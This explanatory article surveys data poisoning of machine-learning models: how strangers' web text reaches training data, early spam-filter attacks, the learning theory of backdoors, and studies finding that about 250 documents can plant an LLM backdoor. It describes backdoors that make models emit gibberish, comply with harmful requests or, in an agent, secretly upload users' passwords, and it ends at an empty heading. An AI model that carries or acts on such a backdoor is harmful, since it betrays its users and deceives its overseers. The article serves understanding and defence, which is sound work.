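# Data poisoning by users, and why training data is hard to audit

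## Who can write to training data, and what poisoning it means

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding to a machine-learning model's training data, the examples it learns from, to change what it learns. For the models behind chatbots and image generators, most of these examples come from people who never worked for the developer, such as those who wrote a web page, posted a drawing, published some code or gave an answer a thumbs-down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. Developers of large language models now collect text from much of the public web, so many more people can try to poison it.

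### How a model learns from examples

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, and code that uses them to predict the next token of a text. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word.) OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned some other way, and the model has to fill in the missing word. At first it predicts more or less at random. The training program compares each prediction with the actual word and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. After enough repetitions on many texts, the model predicts "right" or "around", because that is what people tend to write there. Image generators learn in a comparable way from pictures paired with captions.

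This procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true. It uses the text itself as the only standard of correctness, so a false sentence changes the parameters just as a true one does. Cleaning up afterwards is hard because the parameters hold no record of which sentence changed them. Most examples leave only a diffuse trace, but Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which models reproduced passages of training text word for word. OpenAI's statement that its models retain no copies of what they trained on is therefore too strong as a general claim about language models.

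### Pretraining, and the people who write the web

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it mostly uses text or images gathered from the web. Commercial developers publish little about their pretraining data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size only as trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) can give more exact figures because the Allen Institute for AI releases all the data behind its Olmo language models. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was then trained on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" stage that concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom it to long documents.

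Most raw training data comes from crawlers, programs that visit web pages and store copies. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot. Many training sets also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. Its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's pretraining came from Common Crawl.

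Site owners decide what appears on their pages and can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file of instructions for visiting programs. But much of the web's content comes from people who don't own a site. Artists upload pictures to shared galleries, programmers put code in public repositories, forum members post, and volunteers edit Wikipedia. Earlier research on poisoning targeted Wikipedia, even though it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's dataset by Graf and colleagues' count. Readers can also comment under articles. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment software on 3.4% of them. Buyers of automated advertising can't get text into the training data this way, because their ads appear on other people's pages but the ad text doesn't appear in the plain text extracted from the crawl.

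### The curation pipeline

Developers turn crawled pages into training data with a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps. Text extraction removes menus and other boilerplate. Rule-based filters drop pages that come from blocked addresses or are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language filter keeps pages in the languages the developer wants. A quality classifier, itself a small model, then scores each page, and the pipeline drops those below a threshold. Another step removes duplicates.

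To find out how much of a stranger's text gets through, Graf and colleagues took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with short questions and answers of their own, and applied the extraction tool and filters that Olmo 3's developers used. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the affected pages, the language filter 40.4% of the rest, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what remained, which makes about 5.5% for the filters together. Removing duplicates made no difference. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random crawled page ends up in the training data:

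P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is roughly one page in 750. Someone who tries only pages that have a comment section does much better, at about 4%.

The figures come from a simulation in which nobody posted anything on a live site. The 3.4% counts pages with comment software even if a moderator would have removed the comment. The comparison with genuine comments is perhaps more telling, since 7.2% of them passed the filters and the researchers do not regard the difference from 5.5% as significant. The pipeline discards most pages, with or without planted text, because of their language, length or style, and none of its steps checks whether a claim is true.

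### Post-training, and learning that continues after release

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training then trains the model on smaller, chosen datasets to shape how it answers. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and learning from feedback. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training the largest Olmo 3 model took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it.

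Fewer people can write to this data. Some are contractors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers, hired through data platforms, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI names trainers, employees and red teamers (people who probe a model for harmful behaviour), as well as users whose settings allow it. Some of the data is synthetic, meaning that a model produced it.

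Customers' ratings affect a chatbot indirectly. In the standard method, a developer collects judgements about which of several answers people prefer, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) points out that users can corrupt this feedback by repeatedly marking down good answers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that an outsider can reach pretraining by placing text on the web, whereas poisoning any later stage requires access to some component of the training or deployment process. That seems right for hand-picked example answers but is less clear for ratings, because the developer invites customers to submit them, and this may count as access.

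Some systems keep training after release. In the documented real-world cases in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, poisoners fed bad data to such systems after release and relied on the next update to learn from it. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get past it. Somebody also fed VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, many near-copies of one family of ransomware until it misclassified that family.

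Today's large chatbots do not generally update their parameters during a conversation, but frequent new versions have a somewhat similar effect. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so a web page published that spring may already have influenced the model.

### What poisoners aim at

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "poisoning". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some authors restrict the word to changes in training data, while others include attackers who control the training procedure and hand over a doctored model. The review calls the latter model poisoning. People who supply only pages, pictures or ratings are confined to data poisoning, and each item they alter or add for the purpose is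 a poisoned example. They may be after any of the following:

- General degradation: a poisoner publishes masses of broken code so that a coding assistant writes worse programs for everyone.
- A chosen false belief or error: a poisoner posts comments praising one car maker over its rival, hoping that a chatbot will recommend it.
- A backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present in the input: a coding assistant writes sound programs until a request contains a certain phrase, and then adds a security hole.

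General degradation is the easiest to notice because it shows up in the developer's routine performance tests. A chosen error or a backdoor can leave nearly all of the model's other behavior unchanged. Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the poisoner intended. They also check that performance on ordinary inputs has not dropped, since a visible drop would expose the backdoor.

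A poisoner who plants a backdoor never has to interact with the finished model if ordinary users' prompts already contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues count properties of a text, such as its sentence structure, as possible triggers, and they describe attacks triggered by a whole subject, such as political questions. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoors are unusual because the poisoner has to both plant the examples and later supply the trigger, which is true when the trigger is a secret code word.

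### Tricks played on a finished model

Unlike several better-known attacks, poisoning changes a model's parameters. One of those other attacks is to alter an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, small changes to images of stop signs have led classifiers to label them as speed limit signs. This doesn't affect how the model classifies unaltered images.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, so instructions hidden in a document or web page can pass for legitimate ones. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models to read, and found such instructions in a few of them.

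A planted page can mislead a chatbot with web search without containing hidden instructions. The chatbot finds the page and repeats its false claim. This differs from poisoning, in which the model learns the claim during training. If the site owner deletes the page, an answer that relied on search recovers once the page drops out of the results, but a model trained on the claim is unaffected until the developer retrains or otherwise corrects it. The same page can mislead a chatbot in both ways, and a wrong answer from a chatbot with web access does not by itself show whether the claim came from search, training or both.

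### Users, intruders and their motives

An intruder steals a password or breaks into a server and changes files that someone else put there. A deliberate user supplies poisoned examples through normal channels, by publishing a page, posting a comment or rating an answer. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher of a dataset also publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file, so that anyone who downloads the data can check that it hasn't changed. Hashes can reveal an intruder's changes, but they don't help against a deliberate user whose page was already false when its hash was computed.

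One known method falls between the two. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content. The purchase may be lawful, but the new content differs from what the dataset's publisher saw, so a hash check does detect the change.

People poison training data for different reasons. Some do it in protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work. They can use Poison Fountain, a web service that generates deliberately faulty text and code for crawlers. Artists who want to protect their own pictures can use Nightshade, a program that alters images to mislead the models that train on them. Another motive is profit. In 2025 Common Crawl itself told businesses that a place in AI training data had become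 as vital as search rankings once were. Accurate marketing written for that purpose isn't poisoning, but firms have the same incentive to publish false claims. Propagandists have reason to treat a future model as a channel to its users, a comparison that Graf and colleagues build on. Some of the people who attacked Tay presumably did it for fun.

TechRadar objects that poisoning may instead damage the models that hospitals and banks use, because these are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article offers no measurements, but someone who poisons data on the open web certainly can't control who collects it.

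### What an audit would have to establish

To certify that training data is free of poisoning, an auditor would need to know where each item came from, whether it is correct, and whether anyone meant it to mislead a model. The record of where an item came from and who changed it is called its provenance. A crawler can record a page's address and the date of the visit, but not who wrote each comment on the page or on whose behalf.

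Checking training data for correctness makes sense for an encyclopedia entry, but much less for a novel, a joke or a restaurant review. It also wouldn't rule out poisoning. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean label" attacks, in which every altered example carries a label that a human checker would accept as right. The poisoning works through a pattern across the examples, so an auditor who checks them one at a time will pass them all.

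Intent is not a property of the text. An enthusiast and a paid promoter can write the same sentence about the same car, and it will have the same effect on the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite a related result about backdoors, which is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about how the attack works. Intent still matters to an auditor who plans to delete whatever is false, because a deliberate falsehood suggests that the same person has planted others and taken care to make them look ordinary, while an honest mistake is little evidence about the rest of the data.

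## How altered examples change what a model learns

### A filter that counts words

The spam filters of the early 2000s learned by counting words, so a reader can work out an attack on them by hand. Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "meeting" occurs in 20 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Dividing one share by the other gives the word's likelihood ratio for spam:

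(20/1,000) / (100/1,000) = 0.2

To score a new message, the filter multiplies the ratios of the words in it, as if words occurred independently. A product far above 1 means spam, so a word with a ratio of 0.2 counts strongly in a message's favour.

Now a spammer sends 200 more messages that contain "meeting", and the user marks them, correctly, as spam. The ratio becomes:

(220/1,200) / (100/1,000) ≈ 1.83

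The word is now evidence of spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with, the probability that a message judged on this word alone is spam rises from 17% to 65%, and invitations from colleagues start to land in the spam folder. Nobody altered a legitimate message or gave a wrong label, and the filter's calculations were correct. But the filter keeps only the counts, and the spammer could add to them.

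### From padded spam to poisoned filters

In 2004, "Bayes poison" meant two different things. Most spammers who padded their messages with innocent words only wanted to get them past a filter that was already trained. Wittel and Wu tested this on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They added random common English words to a short spam message that both filters caught. With 100 added words, SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate, while CRM114 caught every one. The filters' counts did not change, so this was not data poisoning.

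Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, targeted the word counts a spam filter learns from. They used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, and added to each spam message 102 words drawn from a list of the 1,000 most common in English. All labels stayed correct. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a version that first discarded uninformative words, it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. Both versions caught slightly more spam than before, but they also flagged more legitimate mail. By these figures, the plain version wrongly flagged roughly 87 messages before the attack and 235 after it. The experiment is two years older than the attack on worm detection that the NIST taxonomy lists as the first known case of poisoning.

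The test also favored the attacker, because every spam message in the training data carried the extra words. Stern and colleagues concede that in real life all the big spammers would have to cooperate, and that each would do better by dropping out, because padded mail is more likely to end up in the spam folder. A filter that had already seen a lot of clean mail would change only slowly.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed this work and tried an attack on a different part of the ratio. He fed a filter spam messages that each contained a single nonsense word. Each one raised the spam total but not the count of any real spam word, which made those words look rarer in spam than they are. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

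In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues put whole dictionaries into spam messages used to train the SpamBayes filter. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding words to an attack message never weakens the effect of the words already there. With 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The researchers acknowledge that the 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were so long. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the other messages combined.

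Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack that targets a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's staff and products. In their test with 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The attacker needs to know something about the victim's mail, but the filter still works normally for nearly everything else.

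### Loss, gradient and the pull of one example

A neural network has no separate count for each word. Its developer instead looks for the parameters, written θ, that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; example 1) + ... + ℓ(θ; example n)]

The loss ℓ measures how bad the model's prediction is for one example. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Nobody can solve for the best parameters θ directly, so the training program works in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

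Because L is an average, its gradient is the average of the gradients of the individual examples. Each example thus pulls on the parameters, and a poisoned one has the same weight of 1/n as any other. But the pulls differ a lot in strength. Take a classifier that multiplies each feature x of an input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. The correct label y is +1 or −1. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), one example pulls on the weight of feature x by

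y × x × 1/(1 + e^(ys))

If the example lacks the feature, x is zero and so is the pull. The last factor depends on how well the model already handles the example. It is about 0.95 when the model is confidently wrong (ys = −3) and about 0.05 when it is confidently right (ys = 3), so an example the model has already fitted barely changes it. Language models behave in much the same way. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 99%, that token's score gets a push of only 0.01.

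Each training example pulls the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on that example, and training settles where these pulls cancel. To change what the model learns, a poisoner needs examples whose pull the rest of the data does not cancel. Giving examples wrong labels is only one way to do this.

### Wrong labels, and right ones that mislead

Flipping labels at random has surprisingly little effect. If a random 100 of 1,000 cat photographs are labelled "dog", then among similar pictures nine are labelled "cat" for every one labelled "dog". The average loss is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 90%, so it still answers "cat". *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites the general result that many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy despite random flips, provided the flip rate is below one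 half.

A poisoner would put the same 100 flipped labels where no correctly labelled examples contradict them. Suppose exactly 100 of the photographs show hairless cats, and all of these are now labelled "dog". The model learns that hairless cats are dogs and still recognises the other 900 cats. Text from the web has no separate labels, but the next words serve as labels. A page that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia amounts to a flipped label, and all the pages that give Canberra counteract it.

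Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, as the spam attacks did. With images, someone adds a faint pattern to photographs of ships and leaves them labelled "ship". Because the pattern appears with that label, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of a ship, and later classify a picture of a truck as a ship if it contains the pattern. The attack can fail because the altered photographs still look like ships. Once the model classifies a photograph correctly by the ship's shape, that example has little further effect on training, and the model may never give the pattern much weight.

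Many of the more effective clean-label attacks use a stand-in model to compute the pattern they add. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that such a model is not always necessary. Its attack uses a pattern from a fixed formula that requires no training data, and it outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that also limited how much they changed the pixels. A poisoner may therefore need less knowledge and computing power than earlier work suggested.

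### Why a rare trigger is learned cheaply

To plant a backdoor, a poisoner supplies examples in which the trigger occurs together with the behaviour they want. In the simple classifier above, suppose one feature equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, this feature is 0 in every clean example, so the clean examples have no effect on its weight, however many there are. The poisoned examples all push the weight in the same direction. Someone who wants a model to learn that Australia's capital is Sydney has to outweigh the pages that correctly name Canberra, but ordinary pages contain no examples of how to respond to a phrase that nobody uses. Learning the backdoor therefore lowers the loss on the poisoned examples without raising it on the clean ones.

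Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss. This works against the trigger because it pulls every weight towards zero, including the trigger's.

The same reasoning suggests why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. If a developer goes through the data once, in batches of a fixed size, each of 250 poisoned documents contributes once to the trigger's weight, whether the dataset has a million other documents or a billion. This argument is rough because it ignores the penalty and any change in step size during training.

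Real networks respond to a trigger through internal features built from many parameters, rather than through one parameter set aside for it, and ordinary inputs use the same features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a way to locate a backdoor among these features. The method is to run a classifier on clean inputs that it classifies correctly, run it again on the same inputs with the trigger added, and take the difference between the average activity in a chosen layer in each run. This difference is a direction in feature space along which the trigger shifts an input into the region where the model gives the poisoner's answer. An input without the original trigger could presumably end up in that region too, if something else about it shifts the features the same way.

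Clean data can counteract a backdoor of this kind if they vary along the trigger's direction. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues proved in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) that, for a family of simple classifiers, a trigger of a given strength does the most damage along the direction in which the clean data vary least. The clean data do little to constrain the classifier's weight in that direction.

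Their other result is odder. They poisoned 5% of the training images for ResNet-18, a standard image network, and varied the strength of the trigger in those images while always testing with the same one. One would expect a stronger training trigger to give a stronger backdoor. Attack success did rise at first, but then it fell, and accuracy on clean images went up throughout. The pull formula explains this. When the trigger is very conspicuous, a small weight on it is enough to classify the poisoned images as the poisoner wants. They then stop pulling, and the small weight is too small for the fainter trigger used in the test. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derive how far the learned weights point along the trigger's direction, as a function of the training strength α:

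h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C do not depend on α. The expression grows with α until it peaks at α = √(B/C), then shrinks roughly as 1/α. The proofs assume classifiers built on a weighted sum and Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. The ResNet runs show the same pattern in a deep network, but they used only two classes of images and don't prove that the pattern is general.

### A theory of why backdoors are easy

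How strong must a trigger be if the poisoner controls only a small fraction π of the data? Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, answer this exactly for a model with a single neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The model's answer is the sign of f. The first term is a linear classifier like the one above, and the second depends on the square of one feature, u·x. The poisoner adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples of one class and relabels them as the other class. Unlike in the ResNet experiment, α is the same in training and in use.

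Without the squared term, the poisoned examples shift the weights w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α further along that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². To get the same effect from a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong. With the squared term, if u lines up with the trigger, the poison makes β grow as πα². A triggered input multiplies that by α² again, so the effect grows as πα⁴, and a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In a synthetic test with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 5, the attack succeeded on 70% of triggered inputs with the squared term and 33% without it.

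Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 93% in both cases, as the theory predicts. To first order, the poison makes one class slightly easier to classify correctly and the other slightly harder, and the two effects cancel. The remaining change in accuracy is of order π², which a performance test will hardly detect when π is small.

Neural networks are useful because they can form new features, and if this result carries over to large models, the same ability makes them vulnerable. Whether it does depends on several assumptions, most importantly that u lines up with the trigger. Seddik and Seddik mostly impose this alignment instead of letting it emerge from training. When they did learn u through training, its overlap with the trigger reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum, but they tested this with 10% poison, far more than a stranger could get into a web-scale dataset. The theory also requires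 less overlap as poison becomes rarer, from about 56% of the maximum at one poisoned example in ten to about 3% at one in a million. But nobody has yet shown that training produces even that much overlap with so few poisoned examples.

The experiments on image datasets support the theory less strongly than they appear to. The runs that check the formulas trained on random samples from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, not on the images themselves, and always used at least 1% poison. On the version based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. But clean accuracy was 97% with the term and 85% without it, while the theory predicts nearly equal values. Something other than the squared term must account for part of that gap. A separate comparison, between networks that could adapt their features and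 networks that could not, did find a difference in the direction the theory predicts.

The text also mistakenly says that a trigger needs less strength along directions in which the clean data vary a lot. Its own formula implies the opposite, since the required strength is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger's direction. If the formula is followed, the theory agrees with Flynn and colleagues. It also agrees with the simple argument about rare triggers, because the required strength drops to zero if the clean data do not vary along the trigger's direction.

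Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The result only partly explains this finding. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows 16-fold, the poisoned fraction π falls to a sixteenth of its earlier value, and the theory then requires a trigger twice as strong. For a truly constant number to be enough, the required trigger strength would have to stay the same. The theory does give good reason to think that a linear model is the wrong guide to how much poisoned data a neural network can tolerate.

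### The limit for any learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poison even an ideal learner could withstand. In their model an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the examples and can put anything at all in their place. The adversary knows the rule that the learner is trying to find, knows the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial learning problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e if the malicious fraction is

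e / (1 + e)

or more. For e = 0.1 this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. In a simplified version, a spam filter trains on 1,000 genuine messages, of which 100 are newsletters that the user wants to receive. The adversary adds 100 copies of the newsletters marked as spam. The filter now sees 100 newsletters with each label. It would see exactly the same if the user hated newsletters and the adversary had added the ones marked as legitimate. Whichever answer the filter settles on, it is wrong in one of the two situations, and then it misjudges a tenth of the genuine mail. The adversary supplied 100 of 1,100 messages, which is the 9%. (A filter that tossed a coin for each newsletter would get only half of them wrong on average, so strictly the limit applies to learners that give a fixed answer to each input.)

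Collecting more data does not help, because the number of malicious examples grows in proportion. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that learning can require many examples even when the malicious fraction is slightly below the limit. If the fraction is a distance Δ below it, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as e/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples this lower bound. However, Kearns and Li show that if the learner chooses from a finite set of rules and less than e/4 of the examples are malicious (2.5% for e = 0.1), the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples will very probably have an error rate below e, though finding this rule can take impractically long.

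Few outsiders could ever control 9% of a web crawl, or even 2.5%, but these figures offer little reassurance about backdoors because e is an average over inputs as they naturally occur. Kearns and Li note that a learner can ignore extremely unlikely examples, since these contribute a negligible amount of error, and inputs with a rare trigger fall into this group. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, a backdoor that works every time adds at most one error per million inputs, and a test on 10,000 ordinary inputs will most likely not contain the trigger. For the theorem to cover such inputs, a developer would have to require an error rate below one in a million, and at that level the limit e/(1 + e) is itself about one malicious example in a million.

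The theorem also concerns errors on the same mix of inputs that produced the genuine training examples, but after release a poisoner can submit inputs containing the trigger as often as they like.

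## How many altered examples it takes

### A share of the data

Researchers used to measure a pretraining attack by the share of the data that was poisoned. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed a poisoner who controls 0.1% of the tokens. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training data to turn them into chatbots. Three of their attacks used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text it had been given, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model prefer one product to its rival, or get a factual comparison wrong.

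All of these attacks except compliance with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts, so Zhang and colleagues also tried it at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%.

If poisoning depends on the share of data altered, an attacker must alter more text in a larger dataset. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so 0.1% would be 5.9 billion. Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could alter 0.1% of a training dataset, because someone who times edits well can alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the data for an earlier Olmo model. Those edits would make up a little under 0.3% of that model's data. But Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's dataset is much smaller, and the same edits would reach only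 about 0.004% of the documents.

However, every model in the experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. For the largest model, this came to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset. They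 mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination and ran every setup with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in all.

The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the inverse of the probability that a language model gives to the average token, which is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

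The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing about the same number of poisoned documents.

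Larger models learn more from each example, but the larger models here also had more clean data, which dilutes the poison, so the two effects could be cancelling out. The runs on half and twice the data partly address this, since they varied the amount of clean data fourfold for a model of fixed size and the attack worked about equally well.

"Near-constant" is still a loose description. The tests place the required number somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could have grown by up to 2.5 times while the datasets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and nobody would have noticed. Suppose it did grow that much and kept growing at the same rate. A dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens would then require about 530 documents. This extrapolates far beyond anything tested, but it suggests that a modest drift would not save a developer. (That counts documents in the finished dataset, and a poisoner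 would have to plant many more.)

The older results are consistent with this once the shares are converted into tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gibberish attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. In Souly and colleagues', 420,000 were enough but roughly 168,000 were not. Neither team varied the length of the poisoned documents, so it is unclear whether the number of documents or tokens matters more.

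### Spacing and fading

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they resumed training an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

However, the attack took more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. This would make sense, since one averaged step can't replace several smaller ones. A stranger's documents would be scattered through a web-scale dataset, so they would rarely share a batch anyway.

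They then trained the backdoored models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the pattern wasn't simple. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, Souly and colleagues draw no rule.

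Their study has other limits. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they do not know whether a backdoor from 250 documents would reach users of a finished chatbot.

### Fine-tuning needs tens of examples, or a thousand

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For every poisoned example, their data included a refusal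 of a harmful request without the trigger, so the data directly showed that only the trigger made a difference.

The number of altered examples needed varies a lot with the task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used one of the easiest tasks, answering a prompt with one of two labels. The training data included 546 clean examples. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 poisoned examples had no effect, 15 gave a success rate of 31%, and 24 gave 94%. A 7-billion-parameter model needed only about 15. These counts understate how often the models saw poisoned examples, because training ran for up to 200 steps of 16 examples, enough to repeat each one five or six times, whereas in pretraining a model may see a web page only once.

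*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model begin its answer with "Sure". The threshold held for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to say "Sure" but then stopped without giving harmful content, so the attack would count as a complete success if measured by the word but a failure if measured by harmful answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, gave at least 99% success in some scenarios, while others stayed below 8% even when 2% of the set was poisoned.

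Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, give the most thorough comparison of how the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data matter in fine-tuning. They put a backdoor in an agent, a model that acts by issuing commands to other software. From a certain date on, the agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's passwords and keys without mentioning it in its reply. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

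No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, however few clean examples there were. Even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. Chance also mattered near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

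The clean examples did make the backdoor less likely to fire when the trigger was absent. Of the 36 installed backdoors in runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. The need for clean examples constrains the attacker Pallakonda and colleagues consider, who trains and publishes a whole model. It hardly constrains someone who poisons web text, because there is always more clean text than poisoned text.

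It seems plausible that this backdoor needs so many examples because its trigger is less distinctive. Every conversation in the data contains a date, so the model has to learn to treat some dates differently from others. It also has to produce an exact command. But Pallakonda and colleagues did not vary the trigger or the command. They also varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, while Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in their fine-tuning test.

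### An agent backdoor from web text

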